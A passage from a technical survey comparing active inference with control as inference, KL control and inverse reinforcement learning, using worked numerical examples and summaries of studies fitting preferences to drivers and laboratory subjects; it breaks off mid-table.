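His remedy is to restrict the agent's beliefs so that it can vary its policy but must keep the true probabilities of each action's results. The best policy under this restriction follows the soft Bellman equations, so the path formula corresponds to exact inference and the causal model to restricted inference in the same underlying model.

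The restricted agent minimises a variational free energy, F, in which the event that every step is optimal takes the place of the observation. F is an upper bound on the surprise of this event. In the example, if both places have equal prior probability, the event has a probability of 0.56 and a surprise of 0.580. The lowest F the restricted agent can reach is 0.768. It could close the gap only by overestimating its chance of a good outcome.

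A MaxEnt agent also minimises free energy, so treating action as inference does not distinguish active inference from MaxEnt. The difference must come from what each agent's model contains.

### Goals as priors or as likelihoods

Millidge and colleagues traced the difference to where the goals enter the model. Active inference puts them in the prior over observations, and control as inference puts them in a likelihood, the probability of optimality given the state and action. To see why this matters, suppose an agent scores a plan against a biased model p̃(o, s) by

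Σ q(o, s | a) [ln q(s | a) − ln p̃(o, s)].

There are two ways to build the biased model from the agent's forecasts:

- With the goal as a prior, p̃(o, s) = P̃(o) q(s | o, a). The score is then the pragmatic cost minus the information gain, which is G.
- With the goal as a likelihood, p̃(o, s) = p̃(o | s) q(s | a). The beliefs about the state cancel, and the score is just −Σ q(o, s | a) ln p̃(o | s). If we set ln p̃(o | s) equal to the reward for o, this is the expected reward with its sign reversed.

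A goal expressed as a prior has to be combined with the agent's belief about the state after the observation, and a goal expressed as a likelihood with its belief before the observation. The score includes a difference between the two beliefs only when the goal is a prior. The agent looks at the window 52.3 per cent of the time with the goal as a prior and 43.1 per cent with the goal as a likelihood.

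The second version has no separate model of how states produce observations, because the likelihood of observations now represents the goal. Control as inference keeps both. Millidge and colleagues compared its full objective for hidden states with that of active inference:

| Term | Control as inference | Active inference |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward or log preference | Yes | Yes |
| Penalty for changing the odds of random results | Yes, but zero if the agent keeps the true odds | No |
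| Entropy of actions | For policies, not for plans | For policies, not for plans |
| Penalty for ambiguity | Yes | Not as a separate term |
| Information gain | No | Yes |

Active inference includes the ambiguity penalty in its information gain, which equals the entropy of the predicted observations minus the ambiguity. The two objectives differ by that entropy. In the example, adding the ambiguity penalty to the pragmatic cost gives 1.241 for the window and 1.250 for the lamp, so the agent chooses the window 50.2 per cent of the time. Subtracting the entropy of the predicted observations, 0.693 for the window and 0.611 for the lamp, gives the two values of G.

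Control as inference can produce goal-directed exploration, although Millidge and colleagues conclude that, unlike active inference, it leads only to random exploration. An ambiguity penalty steers an agent towards places with clear observations, and a MaxEnt agent that accounts for its future beliefs when planning seeks information it can use. However, control as inference does not reward information that the agent will never use.

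Imohiosen, Watson and Peters (2020), in *Active Inference or Control as Inference?*, argue that the optimality variable isn't an important distinction. They call it "merely a generalization" that lets a modeller use any cost function. Their own version treats a goal as an imaginary future measurement. When someone reaches for a cup, for example, the model combines real measurements of where her hand has been with imaginary measurements of her hand at the cup. Inferring the movements that would best explain all of these measurements gives both an estimate of her hand's current position and a plan. The less noise the modeller assigns to the imaginary measurements, the more strictly the agent has to meet the goal.

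When the dynamics are linear and the noise is Gaussian, this method recovers a standard result from control engineering. Imohiosen and colleagues simulated a system under random controls for 50 steps while a program estimated the system's state. The program then replaced the real measurements with desired ones and reproduced the optimal controller. They conclude that active inference is control as inference with hidden states and a cost defined on observations.

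Their result doesn't contradict that of Millidge and colleagues, because it uses a different score for the future. Their score is the free energy of the desired observation, whereas G averages over all the observations the agent predicts. If light is the desired observation in the example, and the agent's beliefs are exact, their score is −ln 0.5 = 0.693 for the window and −ln 0.7 = 0.357 for the lamp, so the agent chooses the window only 41.7 per cent of the time. Their unification therefore covers goals and state estimation but leaves out the information gain.

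### KL control and an easier inverse problem

In *KL control*, the difference between varied actions and varied states disappears because the agent chooses the probabilities of the next state directly. Todorov (2014), in *Linearly-Solvable Stochastic Optimal Control Problems*, starts from the *passive dynamics* p₀(s′ | s), which describe what the system does without control. The controller replaces them with probabilities u(s′ | s) and incurs a penalty of KL[u ‖ p₀] for the change. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012) explains that this penalty is necessary because the controller would otherwise move to the best state with certainty.

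Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, showed that the controller's total cost over a path, its KL payments minus its rewards, is itself a single KL divergence, between u(ζ) and p₀(ζ) exp(r(ζ)), where r(ζ) is the total reward. The second expression doesn't add up to 1, so the divergence can't always reach zero, but it is smallest when

u(ζ) = p₀(ζ) exp(r(ζ)) / Z.

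Suppose that without control the system would reach light or dark with equal probability, and that the reward for light is ln 4 higher than for dark. The best controller reaches light with probability (0.5 × 4) / (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.8, which equals P̃(light). Millidge and colleagues therefore equate active inference with KL control when states are visible. But an active inference agent usually has to choose from a list of actions, and possibly none of them leads to light 80 per cent of the time.

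According to *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, plain inference with no corrections is KL control. This also gives another way to understand the optimistic agent that believed the lamp would show light 90 per cent of the time instead of 70. If the agent could adjust the lamp, the change would carry a KL divergence penalty of 0.12 nats but raise its average log preference by 0.28, so it would be right to make the change. The agent goes wrong only because it can't adjust the lamp.

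The size of the penalty on control, relative to the rewards, can determine which goal an agent pursues. Kappen and colleagues simulated two hunters on a five-by-five grid with a hare in each corner and a stag in the middle. A hunter could catch a hare alone. The stag brought a larger reward, but both hunters had to be there to catch it. Kappen and colleagues divided all the rewards by λ and left the KL penalty unchanged. When λ was 10, each hunter went to the nearest hare, and when it was 0.1, they cooperated to catch the stag. Changing an active inference agent's precision could not have this effect.

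Kappen and colleagues also compared their method, KL control, with Friston's 2009 free-energy formulation. KL control computes a course of action that can change over time, while Friston's agent looks for controls that produce a fixed long-run distribution of states. They describe his formulation as the special case of KL control in which the horizon is infinite and the dynamics and costs don't change over time.

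Many control problems don't fit KL control. Kappen and colleagues acknowledge that for a given set of actions and costs, there may be no passive dynamics that reproduce those costs. *Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2010) points out that the ideal distribution over paths then differs from the one the optimal policy would produce, and suggests choosing the policy whose path distribution is closest to the ideal one in KL divergence.

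When a problem does fit, it is unusually easy to solve. Let z(s) = exp(V(s)) be the *desirability* of state s, where V(s) is its value including later control costs. If the problem ends when the agent reaches a final state, the desirability of every other state satisfies

z(s) = exp(r(s)) Σ p₀(s′ | s) z(s′).

This equation is linear in z, so a computer can solve it for all states at once with linear algebra. Problems of this kind are called *linearly solvable*. The best control is u(s′ | s) = p₀(s′ | s) z(s′) / Σ p₀(s″ | s) z(s″), where the sum runs over the possible next states s″.

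The inverse problem is even easier, because an observer who knows the passive dynamics can divide u by p₀ to get the desirabilities, up to a common factor. If an agent reaches light 80 per cent of the time and would have reached it 50 per cent of the time without control, the ratios are 1.6 for light and 0.4 for dark, so light is four times as desirable. If it would have reached light 90 per cent of the time without control, then control has made light less likely. The ratios are now 0.89 and 2, so dark is 2.25 times as desirable, even though the agent usually reaches light.

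Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, built a method on this idea. It finds the values that make the observed transitions most probable, then computes the reward of each non-final state from

r(s) = V(s) − ln Σ p₀(s′ | s) exp(V(s′)).

The first step has no local maxima below the global one and needs only the number of times the agent entered and left each state. The method never has to work out the agent's best behaviour, whereas other methods must do so again for every reward they try. In a grid world where moves succeeded nine times in ten, it gave the same result as MaxEnt IRL about 20 times faster. Because the grid was an ordinary Markov decision process and only approximately linearly solvable, the inferred policy's expected cost was 6 per cent above the optimum on a grid of size 9 and 0.3 per cent above on one of size 40. Dvijotham and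 Todorov supplied the exact visit frequencies, so this test doesn't show how well the method works with a short record.

They also identified MaxEnt IRL as the inverse of a linearly solvable control problem with uniform passive dynamics. This match is exact only if every state has the same number of possible next states. In the example of three equally good paths, two of which share their first road, a driver with uniform passive dynamics would take each of the two first roads half the time. The path with its own first road would have probability 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each, whereas MaxEnt gives each path 1/3. Adding the logarithm of the number of options to the reward at each junction removes the discrepancy.

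Uniform passive dynamics describe bodies poorly because bodies have momentum. *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning* used a linearly solvable model for worms, with inertia as the passive dynamics. A worm moving in a straight line can't turn suddenly towards a reward, and an observer who ignored its inertia could mistake its failure to turn for a lack of interest.

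### Is the difference only notation?

Several of the differences disappear if we redefine the reward. When all plans have the same length, we can replace P̃ with r = ln P̃ + c. Levine shows how to absorb an agent's prior tendency to favour some actions into the reward for those actions. A MaxEnt agent's precision is a multiplier on its reward. Active inference defines preferences over observations, while reinforcement learning usually defines rewards over states. This difference also disappears, because Wei shows that the expected log preference for observations is an ordinary reward R(s, a), averaged over the agent's belief.

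The bonus for varied states can also become part of an ordinary reward if the agent sees the state and follows a policy. The entropy of the next state then depends only on the current state and the action, so we can add it to R(s, a). For the flickering lamp, this adds 0.50 to the reward. But the new reward depends on how the lamp behaves as well as on what the agent prefers. If somebody repaired the lamp, the active inference agent would lose its bonus, while an agent that liked the lamp itself would keep it. For fixed plans, the conversion can fail even when the agent sees each state as it arrives, because the entropy of a state two steps ahead depends on the whole forecast for the first step.

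No ordinary reward can reproduce the information gain about hidden states. An ordinary reward's expected value is an average over the agent's belief. If the agent gives L and R a probability of 0.5 each, the expected reward for looking through the window must therefore be the average of the rewards for looking when it is certain of L and when it is certain of R. The information gain is zero in both of those cases, because an agent that is certain has nothing to learn, but it is 0.368 when the probabilities are equal.

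We might try to imitate it by giving a MaxEnt agent a fixed bonus of 0.368 for looking at the window. This works for the first look but fails for the next one:

| Probability of choosing the window | First look | After light at the window | After dark at the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active inference agent | 52.3% | 57.8% | 36.0% |
| MaxEnt agent | 43.1% | 54.1% | 32.7% |
| MaxEnt agent with a fixed bonus for the window | 52.3% | 63.0% | 41.3% |

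All three agents consider only one look at a time. After the active inference agent has seen either light or dark, it is less uncertain about the state, so its bonus shrinks to 0.146, while the fixed bonus stays the same.

No other reward for states, actions or observations would do better. With any such reward, the window's advantage over the lamp at a belief of 0.5 must be halfway between its advantages at 0.9 and 0.1. Under the softmax rule, this advantage equals the log odds of choosing the window. For the active inference agent, it is 0.313 after light and −0.575 after dark. The halfway point is −0.131, but the agent's value on the first look is 0.091.

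A reward can reproduce these choices only if it depends on the belief itself. Wei formalizes active inference as a belief MDP whose reward is the expected log preference plus the information gain. This reward is concave in the belief, so the reward for a mixture of two beliefs is at least the weighted average of their separate rewards. In an ordinary problem with hidden states, the optimal value is instead convex in the belief, so more certain beliefs are generally worth more.

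If we allow a MaxEnt agent to have the negative expected free energy, −G, as its immediate reward, it scores a single look exactly as an active inference agent does. Over several looks, the two agents can still differ in whether they plan for later belief updates, but that difference comes from the planning method, not from how either framework represents goals.

The two frameworks differ only in notation for agents that see the state, as long as the agents follow policies and the reward may depend on actions. For agents that can't see the state, this is true only if "reward" includes a reward for being in a particular state of knowledge, which most inverse reinforcement learning methods don't consider.

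| | Active inference | MaxEnt IRL | What removes the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held fixed | Preferences | Recorded behaviour | Nothing: the tasks differ |
| Surprise | The agent's, at what it observes | The observer's, at what the agent does | Nothing: the tasks differ |
| Goal | P̃ | r | r = ln P̃ + c, for plans of equal length |
| Random results, visible state | Rewards varied states and varied actions | Rewards varied actions | Adding state entropy to R(s, a), for policies |
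| Hidden states | Values information for its own sake | Values information only for later reward | A reward that depends on the belief |
| Chance of choosing the window | 52.3% | 43.1% | Adding the information gain |

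## Learning an active inference agent's preferences from its behaviour

An observer must assume how the window-and-lamp agent chooses its actions before inferring its preferences, because an active inference agent and a MaxEnt agent with the same preferences choose differently. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (MaxEnt IRL) assumes a MaxEnt agent. The observer can instead assume that the agent minimises expected free energy, G, and look for the preferences that make its recorded actions most probable.

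### The fitting recipe

The observer needs a record of what the agent saw and did, and a model of the agent with some unknown numbers in it. These numbers, written together as θ, can include the preferences P̃, the probabilities in the agent's generative model and the precision. The observer starts with a guess at θ and then goes through the following steps:

1. Replay the agent's beliefs, by applying Bayes' rule to each recorded action and observation.
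2. Compute G for every action the agent could have taken at each step.
3. Convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax rule, and find the probability of the action the agent actually took.
4. Add up the logarithms of these probabilities: L(θ) = Σ ln π(aₜ | bₜ; θ).
5. Change θ so as to raise L, and repeat.

*World Model Learning From Demonstrations With Active Inference* (Wei, Garcia and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a nested loop, because every change to θ also changes the beliefs and the scores.

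Suppose the agent looks at the window, sees light and looks at the window again. If P̃(light) is 0.8, its two choices have probabilities of 0.523 and 0.578, which multiply to 0.30. If P̃(light) is 0.94, the product is 0.28. The two choices are therefore very slight evidence for the weaker preference, 0.8, and the observer needs a much longer record to tell the two preferences apart.

The recipe is a form of MaxEnt IRL if the agent follows a softmax policy that takes its later choices into account. We can take the soft Bellman equations, put the belief b in place of the state, and put −G in place of the reward:

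Q(b, a) = −G(b, a) + Σ p(o | b, a) V(b′)

V(b) = ln Σ exp(Q(b, a)).

G(b, a) is the score for the next step alone, and the policy is again exp(Q − V). The observer adjusts P̃, which contributes the expected log preference to −G, rather than adjusting the reward directly as in ordinary MaxEnt IRL. −G also includes an information gain bonus, which has a fixed weight of 1 and a size that depends on the agent's model.

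For a first look at a precision of 1, the log odds of choosing the window are 0.368 − 0.2r, where r is ln P̃(light) − ln P̃(dark). The 0.368 is the information gain, and the 0.2 is the difference between the two places' chances of light. If the agent chooses the window on 523 of 1,000 first looks, the recorded log odds are 0.092. Solving for r gives 1.38, so P̃(light) is 0.80. An observer who leaves out the information gain solves −0.2r = 0.092 instead, gets an r of −0.46 and a P̃(light) of 0.39, and concludes that the agent prefers the dark.

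| Agent, with a true P̃(light) of 0.80 | Looks at the window | P̃(light) inferred using −G | P̃(light) inferred using reward alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active inference agent | 52.3% | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| MaxEnt agent | 43.1% | 0.96 | 0.80 |

The recipe also fails when an observer fits G to a MaxEnt agent. The observer sees the agent neglect the informative window and infers that it has a very strong preference for light.

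*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) gives a general framework for such errors. It defines a *planner* as a function from an agent's parameters, such as its goals and beliefs, to its behaviour, and an *inverse planner* as a function from behaviour back to parameters. Applying the inverse planner and then the planner gives a *projection*, which is the chosen model's closest match to the observed behaviour. The 0.96 in the table comes from projecting a MaxEnt agent onto the set of active inference agents. Fitting a model always returns some preferences, even if the agent lacks the structure the observer assumed.

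The observer can check the assumption against choices left out of the fit. After seeing dark at the window, an active inference agent with a P̃(light) of 0.96 would return there only 18 per cent of the time, while the MaxEnt agent returns 33 per cent of the time. The observer would therefore find the mistake by recording how often the agent returns.

Jarrett and colleagues want to describe imperfect decisions, such as those in healthcare, rather than only imitate them. They therefore separate an agent's rule for turning observations into beliefs from its rule for turning beliefs into actions, and allow for faults in both. None of the earlier maximum-entropy methods they compare handles hidden states.

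### Learning preferences from what an expert sees

Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021), in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, avoided the computationally intensive inner loop by learning the preferences from an expert's observations, without calculating how probable the expert's actions were.

They started by rewriting G recursively, so that the score of an action is its score for the next step plus the lowest G available afterwards. This has the same form as the Bellman equation for the best policy, with −G as the value. The corresponding reward is

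ln P̃(oₜ₊₁) − ln [p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) / q(sₜ₊₁ | oₜ₊₁)],

where the first term is the log preference and the rest is, on average, the information gain. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can then maximise this reward, provided that somebody supplies P̃.

Earlier active inference agents often used a *global preference*, such as a bell curve centred on the goal. This works badly for the mountain car, which first has to back away from its goal. Shin and colleagues replaced it with a *local preference*, P̃(oₜ₊₁ | oₜ), which depends on the agent's current observation. They trained a neural network on 5,000 pairs of successive observations from an expert to predict the next observation from the current one, and used its prediction as the preference. The agent therefore prefers to see itself back up the opposite hill when the expert's car does so.

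They tested the method on three standard control tasks: the mountain car, CartPole (a moving cart balances a pole) and Acrobot (a jointed arm swings itself upwards). They averaged each result over 50 runs. They also compared the method with MaxEnt IRL and with *behavioural cloning*, which learns to copy the expert's action in each situation without inferring any goal.

| | Mountain car | CartPole | Acrobot |
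|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with MaxEnt IRL | Better | Better | MaxEnt IRL failed to learn |
| Compared with behavioural cloning | About the same | Worse | About the same |

The comparison with MaxEnt IRL is weak evidence for active inference. Shin and colleagues used the original MaxEnt algorithm, which needs a finite list of states, so they divided the continuous positions and speeds into cells. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and they blame this for the failure on Acrobot. Their own method used neural networks and needed no cells. A fair test would compare it with a version of MaxEnt IRL that also uses neural networks.

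Removing parts of the method gave clearer results. With a global preference, the mountain-car agent hardly learned at all, and the CartPole agent learned more slowly. Training on some of the expert's data helped on the mountain car and Acrobot but not on CartPole. The information term made no significant difference on any task, and the CartPole agent learned faster at first without it. (The paper's table and its discussion number these variants differently, so the matching of results to variants relies on the descriptions in the discussion.)

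The small effect of the information term is to be expected, because in all three tasks the agent can see the full state and each action has only one possible result. Once the agent knows how its environment works, it has nothing left to learn. Shin and colleagues suggest that the term caused the slow start on CartPole because it is unstable while the agent is still learning its model. The experiments therefore show the value of a local preference but hardly test whether the information term matters.

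The larger problem is that the network learns to forecast the expert's next observation, which depends on physics as well as the expert's goals. If the window-and-lamp agent were the expert, 60 per cent of its first looks would show light, so an observer who used the forecast as a preference would set P̃(light) to 0.60 instead of 0.80. If somebody then repaired the lamp so that it always showed light, the figure would rise to 0.79, although the agent's preferences had not changed. In KL control, an observer separates goals from physics by dividing the expert's forecast by the forecast for the same system without control. Shin and colleagues do not make this correction.

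They say that their approach frees inverse reinforcement learning from being ill-posed. Their method estimates what the expert will see next, which has a unique answer given enough data but is different from what the expert wants. The difference may not matter for imitation in an unchanged environment. In a new environment, the forecast could direct the agent towards observations that it can't reach or that no longer lead to the goal.

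### Drivers who follow other cars

Two studies applied the full method to human driving. Both used a public dataset of drone recordings of traffic and assumed that drivers have preferences over hidden states.

In *World Model Learning From Demonstrations*, Wei and colleagues fitted a model to drivers' acceleration and steering on highways. The model had 30 hidden states and 60 basic actions, and its observations included the driver's own motion, the distance and speed of the car ahead, and the shape of the road. They had to infer the driver's preferences and world model together, and did not constrain the world model to match the real road.

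On new recordings, the simulated drivers' controls differed from the real ones by between 0.11 and 0.14 m/s² on average. A neural network trained by behavioural cloning did better, at 0.08 m/s², but its error rose to 0.135 with a different set of inputs. The researchers then let the fitted agents drive in simulations of 15 recorded scenes. No agent hit the car ahead, and on average they finished 13 metres from where the real driver did. But some left their lane, did not return, and finished up to 100 metres away.

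The fitted model shows how this happened. The simulated driver's observations were noisier in the states it considered undesirable, and it believed that it was hard to get from those states to desirable ones. Real drivers rarely leave their lane, and fitting can reproduce this by giving the simulated driver a preference against being outside it. But G also includes ambiguity, so fitting can instead make the observations outside the lane very noisy, which also keeps the driver in the lane. Only a driver with the right preferences and a realistic model would steer back after drifting out, and the recordings contain almost no examples of drivers doing so.

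Wei and colleagues call this a form of "causal confusion", because the fit attributes an action to the wrong cause. They reduced the problem by giving the agents inputs based on research into how people steer, namely the directions to the car ahead and to a nearby point in the centre of the lane. Agents with these inputs stayed much closer to the lane, but the change did not correct the faulty explanation of why drivers stay in lane.

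Wei, McDonald and colleagues (2023), in *An Active Inference Model of Car Following*, studied a simpler task and constrained the fit more. They selected 1,254 recordings, averaging 14 seconds, of drivers on a highway in China following another car without changing lanes. The modelled driver controlled only acceleration and observed the distance to the car ahead, the difference in speed, and *looming*, which is how fast the image of the car ahead grows relative to the image's size. The model had 20 hidden states and 15 actions, and planned up to three seconds ahead.

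The researchers point out that a record of driving can't distinguish a driver who wants a small gap from one who expects the gap to grow to the size they want. They therefore maximised the sum of two quantities:

Σ ln π(aₜ | bₜ; θ) + λ Σ ln p(oₜ | earlier observations and actions; θ).

The first sum measures how well the model predicts the driver's actions, and the second measures how well the driver's own model predicts what the driver sees. A larger λ makes the observer more confident that drivers understand traffic. The researchers tried values of 0.2, 1 and 4 and chose 1 as the best compromise. They also penalised very noisy observations so that noise in the fitted model could not explain away avoidance, as it had with lane-keeping.

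They compared the result with a standard rule-based model, which adjusts acceleration towards a desired speed and gap, and with two neural networks trained by behavioural cloning. One network used only the latest observation, and the other, which was recurrent, also used earlier ones. They trained each model 15 times from different random starting points and tested it on other drivers in the same lanes and in the opposite lanes, where traffic was faster and less dense.

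| | Rule-based model | Network, latest observation | Recurrent network | Active inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 6 | 4,125 | 6,465 | 7,670 |
| Rank at predicting acceleration, same lanes | 4th | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |
| Rank at predicting acceleration, opposite lanes | 4th | Joint 1st | Joint 1st | Joint 1st |
| Rank at staying near the real car's position, same lanes | 3rd | 1st | 4th | 2nd |
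| Collisions in simulation, same lanes | None | Few | Varied widely between training runs | Varied widely between training runs |

In the same lanes, every model's average position error was between 1.8 and 2.8 metres, which is less than the length of a car. No model had a collision in the opposite lanes. In the same lanes, the best training runs of the active inference model had collisions in at most 1 per cent of tests, but other runs did much worse. The quality of the fit therefore depended on where the search started, which is a serious problem for interpreting the fitted numbers as a driver's preferences.

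The fitted preferences look reasonable. The most preferred observation was a gap of 18 metres, with no difference in speed and no looming. This agrees with the theory that drivers try to keep the difficulty of driving manageable. But the researchers had no independent measure of what the drivers wanted. In dense traffic, drivers may keep an 18-metre gap because a larger one would let other cars cut in, not because they like being that close.

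One test provides better evidence that the fit separated preferences from beliefs. In a simulated crash, the model began to brake correctly, but its belief then stopped responding as the car ahead grew larger in view. The recordings contained no crashes, so the model had never learned what an imminent one looks like. The researchers kept the fitted preferences as a reward and replaced the learned model of traffic with a simple physics model in which the car ahead holds its speed. The new controller avoided every collision in the same scenes, although it strayed far from the real driver's position more often. If the preferences had worked only with the faulty beliefs, this replacement would probably have failed.

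Neither study provides much evidence about whether drivers seek information, because both define risk with the driver's belief after the next observation instead of the belief before it. This adds a penalty equal to the expected information gain. If the window-and-lamp agent preferred state L with probability 0.8, this formula would give 0.916 for the window and 0.834 for the lamp, so the agent would choose the lamp. With the usual definition of risk, it would choose the window.

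This difference mattered less in the computations, because both studies used an approximation which assumes that the driver will know the hidden state after one more step. Such a driver has little reason to act now to find it out. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the approximations in their car-following study made the model worse at evaluating uncertainty, and say they did not investigate information-seeking because following a car is such a simple task. Their results therefore support a model with preferences, beliefs and a dislike of ambiguous observations, but a MaxEnt agent with a suitable reward could behave the same way.

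### Estimating beliefs and rewards together

The car-following study needed an assumption about how accurate drivers' beliefs are. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, examined this assumption in problems where the agent sees the state. They infer the expert's reward together with the expert's own idea of how actions work, T̂(s, a, s′), by maximising the average of

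ln π(a | s; θ) + λ ln T̂(s, a, s′).

Reward and dynamics can substitute for each other because an action looks attractive if it leads to a high-reward state or if the agent wrongly expects it to. Without the second term, the fit can produce a model in which the expert has falsely optimistic beliefs, instead of finding the right reward.

The researchers demonstrated this on a five-by-five grid, where an expert travelled from one corner to the opposite one. They wrote the reward as the log probability of a target state, as in active inference, so the true preference distribution had all its weight on the goal. They fitted the model to 100 journeys of 50 steps each. For comparison, they used the common two-stage method, which estimates the dynamics from the data, then holds them fixed while inferring the reward.

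| Method | Preferred probability of the goal | Goal and its two neighbours together |
|---|---|---|
| True preferences | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two-stage method | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Joint fit, λ = 0.001 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Joint fit, λ = 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| Joint fit, λ = 10 | 0.41 | 0.89 |

Every method gave the goal the highest preference, but only the joint fits with a larger λ concentrated the preferences around it. When λ was 0.001, the expert's estimated beliefs included diagonal moves, which the grid does not allow, and most of these moves pointed towards the goal. The two-stage method also produced impossible moves, but they pointed in no particular direction because the method had no data about parts of the grid that the expert never visited.

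A large λ also makes unfamiliar actions lead to poor results in the fitted dynamics. The dynamics must predict the expert's recorded moves accurately but can vary elsewhere, and poor results for other actions help to explain why the expert didn't take them. An artificial agent that plans with these dynamics therefore stays close to the data. On nine simulated robot problems, with ten expert demonstrations for each, the new methods outperformed the alternatives on six and came very close to the best on two. They did clearly worse on one, where the additional data covered little of the expert's behaviour.

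The tests on these robots measure how well the methods produce good behaviour, not how well they recover what an expert believes. A large λ rules out the false beliefs that an observer of people might want to find, such as the mistaken belief about the lamp that made an agent appear to prefer the dark. Wei and colleagues leave the choice of a suitable prior for biased experts to later work.

An observer who knows the rewards in a set of tasks can instead infer a person's beliefs from their behaviour. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) does this for beliefs about how actions work. Differences between the tasks help to identify the beliefs, which must be the same in all of them. According to the paper, the algorithm could in principle work without known rewards, but the correct beliefs are then usually too difficult to learn in practice. An experimenter who can set the goals in some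 tasks might use those tasks to learn a person's beliefs, then use the beliefs to infer the person's goals in other tasks.

### Fitting people's choices in the laboratory

Psychologists and psychiatrists use this method to describe individuals. They give people a task with known probabilities, assume that each person's internal model follows the structure of the task, and estimate a few parameters for each person. In psychiatry, the aim is to find out whether groups of patients differ in those parameters.

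*Computational Phenotyping in Psychiatry* explains the method with a maze much like the simulated rat's. The unknown parameters include the subject's precision and the strength of their preference for the reward. The paper simulates a subject with known parameter values, then recovers the key values from the subject's choices alone. It also analyses a group of subjects, using what they have in common to improve the estimate for each one, and tests whether the fitted parameters can classify a new subject.

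Researchers call the first step *parameter recovery*. It is essential, because a fitting method that can't recover the known parameters from simulated data can't be trusted with data from real people. But success shows only that the method works when its assumptions are true, and real people may not minimise G as the simulated subjects do by construction.

How much an observer can learn from a record of choices depends on the design of the task. In the window-and-lamp example, with a precision known to be 1, 100 first looks would give a 95 per cent confidence interval for P̃(light) of about 0.36 to 0.97, which is too wide to tell whether the agent preferred light. With 1,000 looks, the interval shrinks to between 0.68 and 0.88. The estimate is imprecise because the preference has little effect on the choice when one place offers only 20 percentage points more light than the other. If one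 place always showed light and the other always dark, 100 choices would narrow the interval to between 0.71 and 0.87. But the observer would learn nothing about the agent's curiosity from this design, because neither place offers any information.

Software has made such fits routine. *Introducing ActiveInference.jl* describes a library in which a researcher specifies the agent, gives each unknown number a prior distribution, and supplies the actions and observations of one or many subjects. Its worked example estimates the precision with which an agent turns its scores into actions. This precision is not a preference. *As One and Many* also tests whether it can be recovered, then fits a single active inference agent to the behaviour of a whole group, in which different members observe, decide and act for the group. The fit assigns the group one precision as if it were one agent, which is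 another example of projection.

Other researchers test whether people behave like active inference agents at all. *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making* fits separate weights to the three parts of G for each participant, one for preferred outcomes and two for kinds of information. Standard active inference weights these parts equally, so one nat of information always compensates for one nat of log preference. By fitting the weights, researchers can identify a person who cares about reward and ignores information, or who cares mostly about information.

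The study compares its model with two reinforcement learning models by the *Bayesian information criterion*, k ln n − 2L, where k is the number of fitted parameters, n the number of data points and L the log likelihood. Lower values are better. The active inference model has five parameters and the simplest alternative has two. With 200 choices, the active inference model would need a log likelihood about 7.9 higher to match the simpler model's score. The penalty for extra parameters prevents a model from being preferred only because it is more flexible, but the comparison can't show that the preferred model is correct.

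Gijsen, Grundei and Blankenburg (2022), in *Active inference and the two-step task*, re-analysed four public datasets from the two-step task, in which a person's first choice usually, but not always, leads to a particular second choice, and the chances of reward change slowly over time. Active inference described behaviour better in two of the datasets, where people relied more on a model of the task and explored in a more directed way. This is what we would expect if G described some people well in some conditions, but it also means that an observer can't assume G from the start.

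*Understanding mechanisms of voluntary engagement of mental effort using active inference* extends the approach to mental effort. It uses the Stroop task, in which people respond to the ink colour of a word that may name a different colour, and compares blocks in which they exert themselves with those in which they relax. The participant's internal model copies the structure of the task. As in the maze, the researcher chooses this structure, and the fitted numbers have meaning only within it.

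### From simulated drivers to artificial observers

More recent driving models include situations where information clearly matters, but they simulate behaviour from preferences chosen in advance. *Resolving uncertainty on the fly* (Engström, Wei and colleagues, 2023) simulates drivers who pass an object that may be hiding a pedestrian, and drivers who divide their attention between the road and another task. The modeller specifies what the driver prefers, such as a speed near the limit, and how strongly. When the driver is passing the object, moving forward both brings the goal closer and gives a better view.

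Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion in an active inference model of human driving*, built on this line of work to derive signals of emotion. Their simulated driver's feelings are positive when its preferences are better met than it had predicted, and its arousal rises as a collision becomes harder to rule out. In simulations where an oncoming car swerved into the driver's lane, arousal rose and feelings became negative until the driver was confident it had avoided a crash.

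If such signals could be compared with measurements of real drivers, they might give an observer evidence about preferences that does not come from actions. A situation with a hidden pedestrian would also test G better than steady car-following, because a driver who slows down could be trying to avoid a crash or trying to see more. Fitting both the preferences and the weight on information to people's behaviour in this situation would show whether drivers value seeing more for its own sake.

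A machine that had to work out what people want would face the same inverse problem. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) proposes that artificial agents should learn a model of the world that includes other agents' models of the world, and with them people's preferences. It illustrates this with a mathematical sketch of Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics, under which an agent acts cautiously to minimise harm to the well-being of others. Caution matters because an agent can be confident but wrong about what someone prefers. For example, a household robot that watched the window-and-lamp agent and ignored its curiosity would infer a P̃(light) of 0.39, and might switch off the lamp to please the agent.

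## What behaviour can and cannot reveal about preferences

The household robot would reach the same wrong conclusion however long it watched, because its model of the agent is wrong. Suppose it has seen enough first looks to know the exact probability that the agent chooses the window, 52.3 per cent. To infer a preference from this figure, the robot still has to assume what the agent believes about the window, how precise the agent's choices are, and whether the agent values information.

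### One equation, four answers

For any precision β and any expected information gain I, the last section's equation for a first look becomes

ln [p / (1 − p)] = β (I − 0.2r).

Here p is the probability of choosing the window, and r is again ln P̃(light) − ln P̃(dark). Solving for r gives

r = 5 (I − ln [p / (1 − p)] / β), with P̃(light) = 1 / (1 + exp(−r)).

With p at 0.523, four observers who put different values of I and β into this equation get four different answers:

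| What the observer assumes | I | β | r | P̃(light) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent cares only about reward | 0 | 1 | −0.46 | 0.39 |
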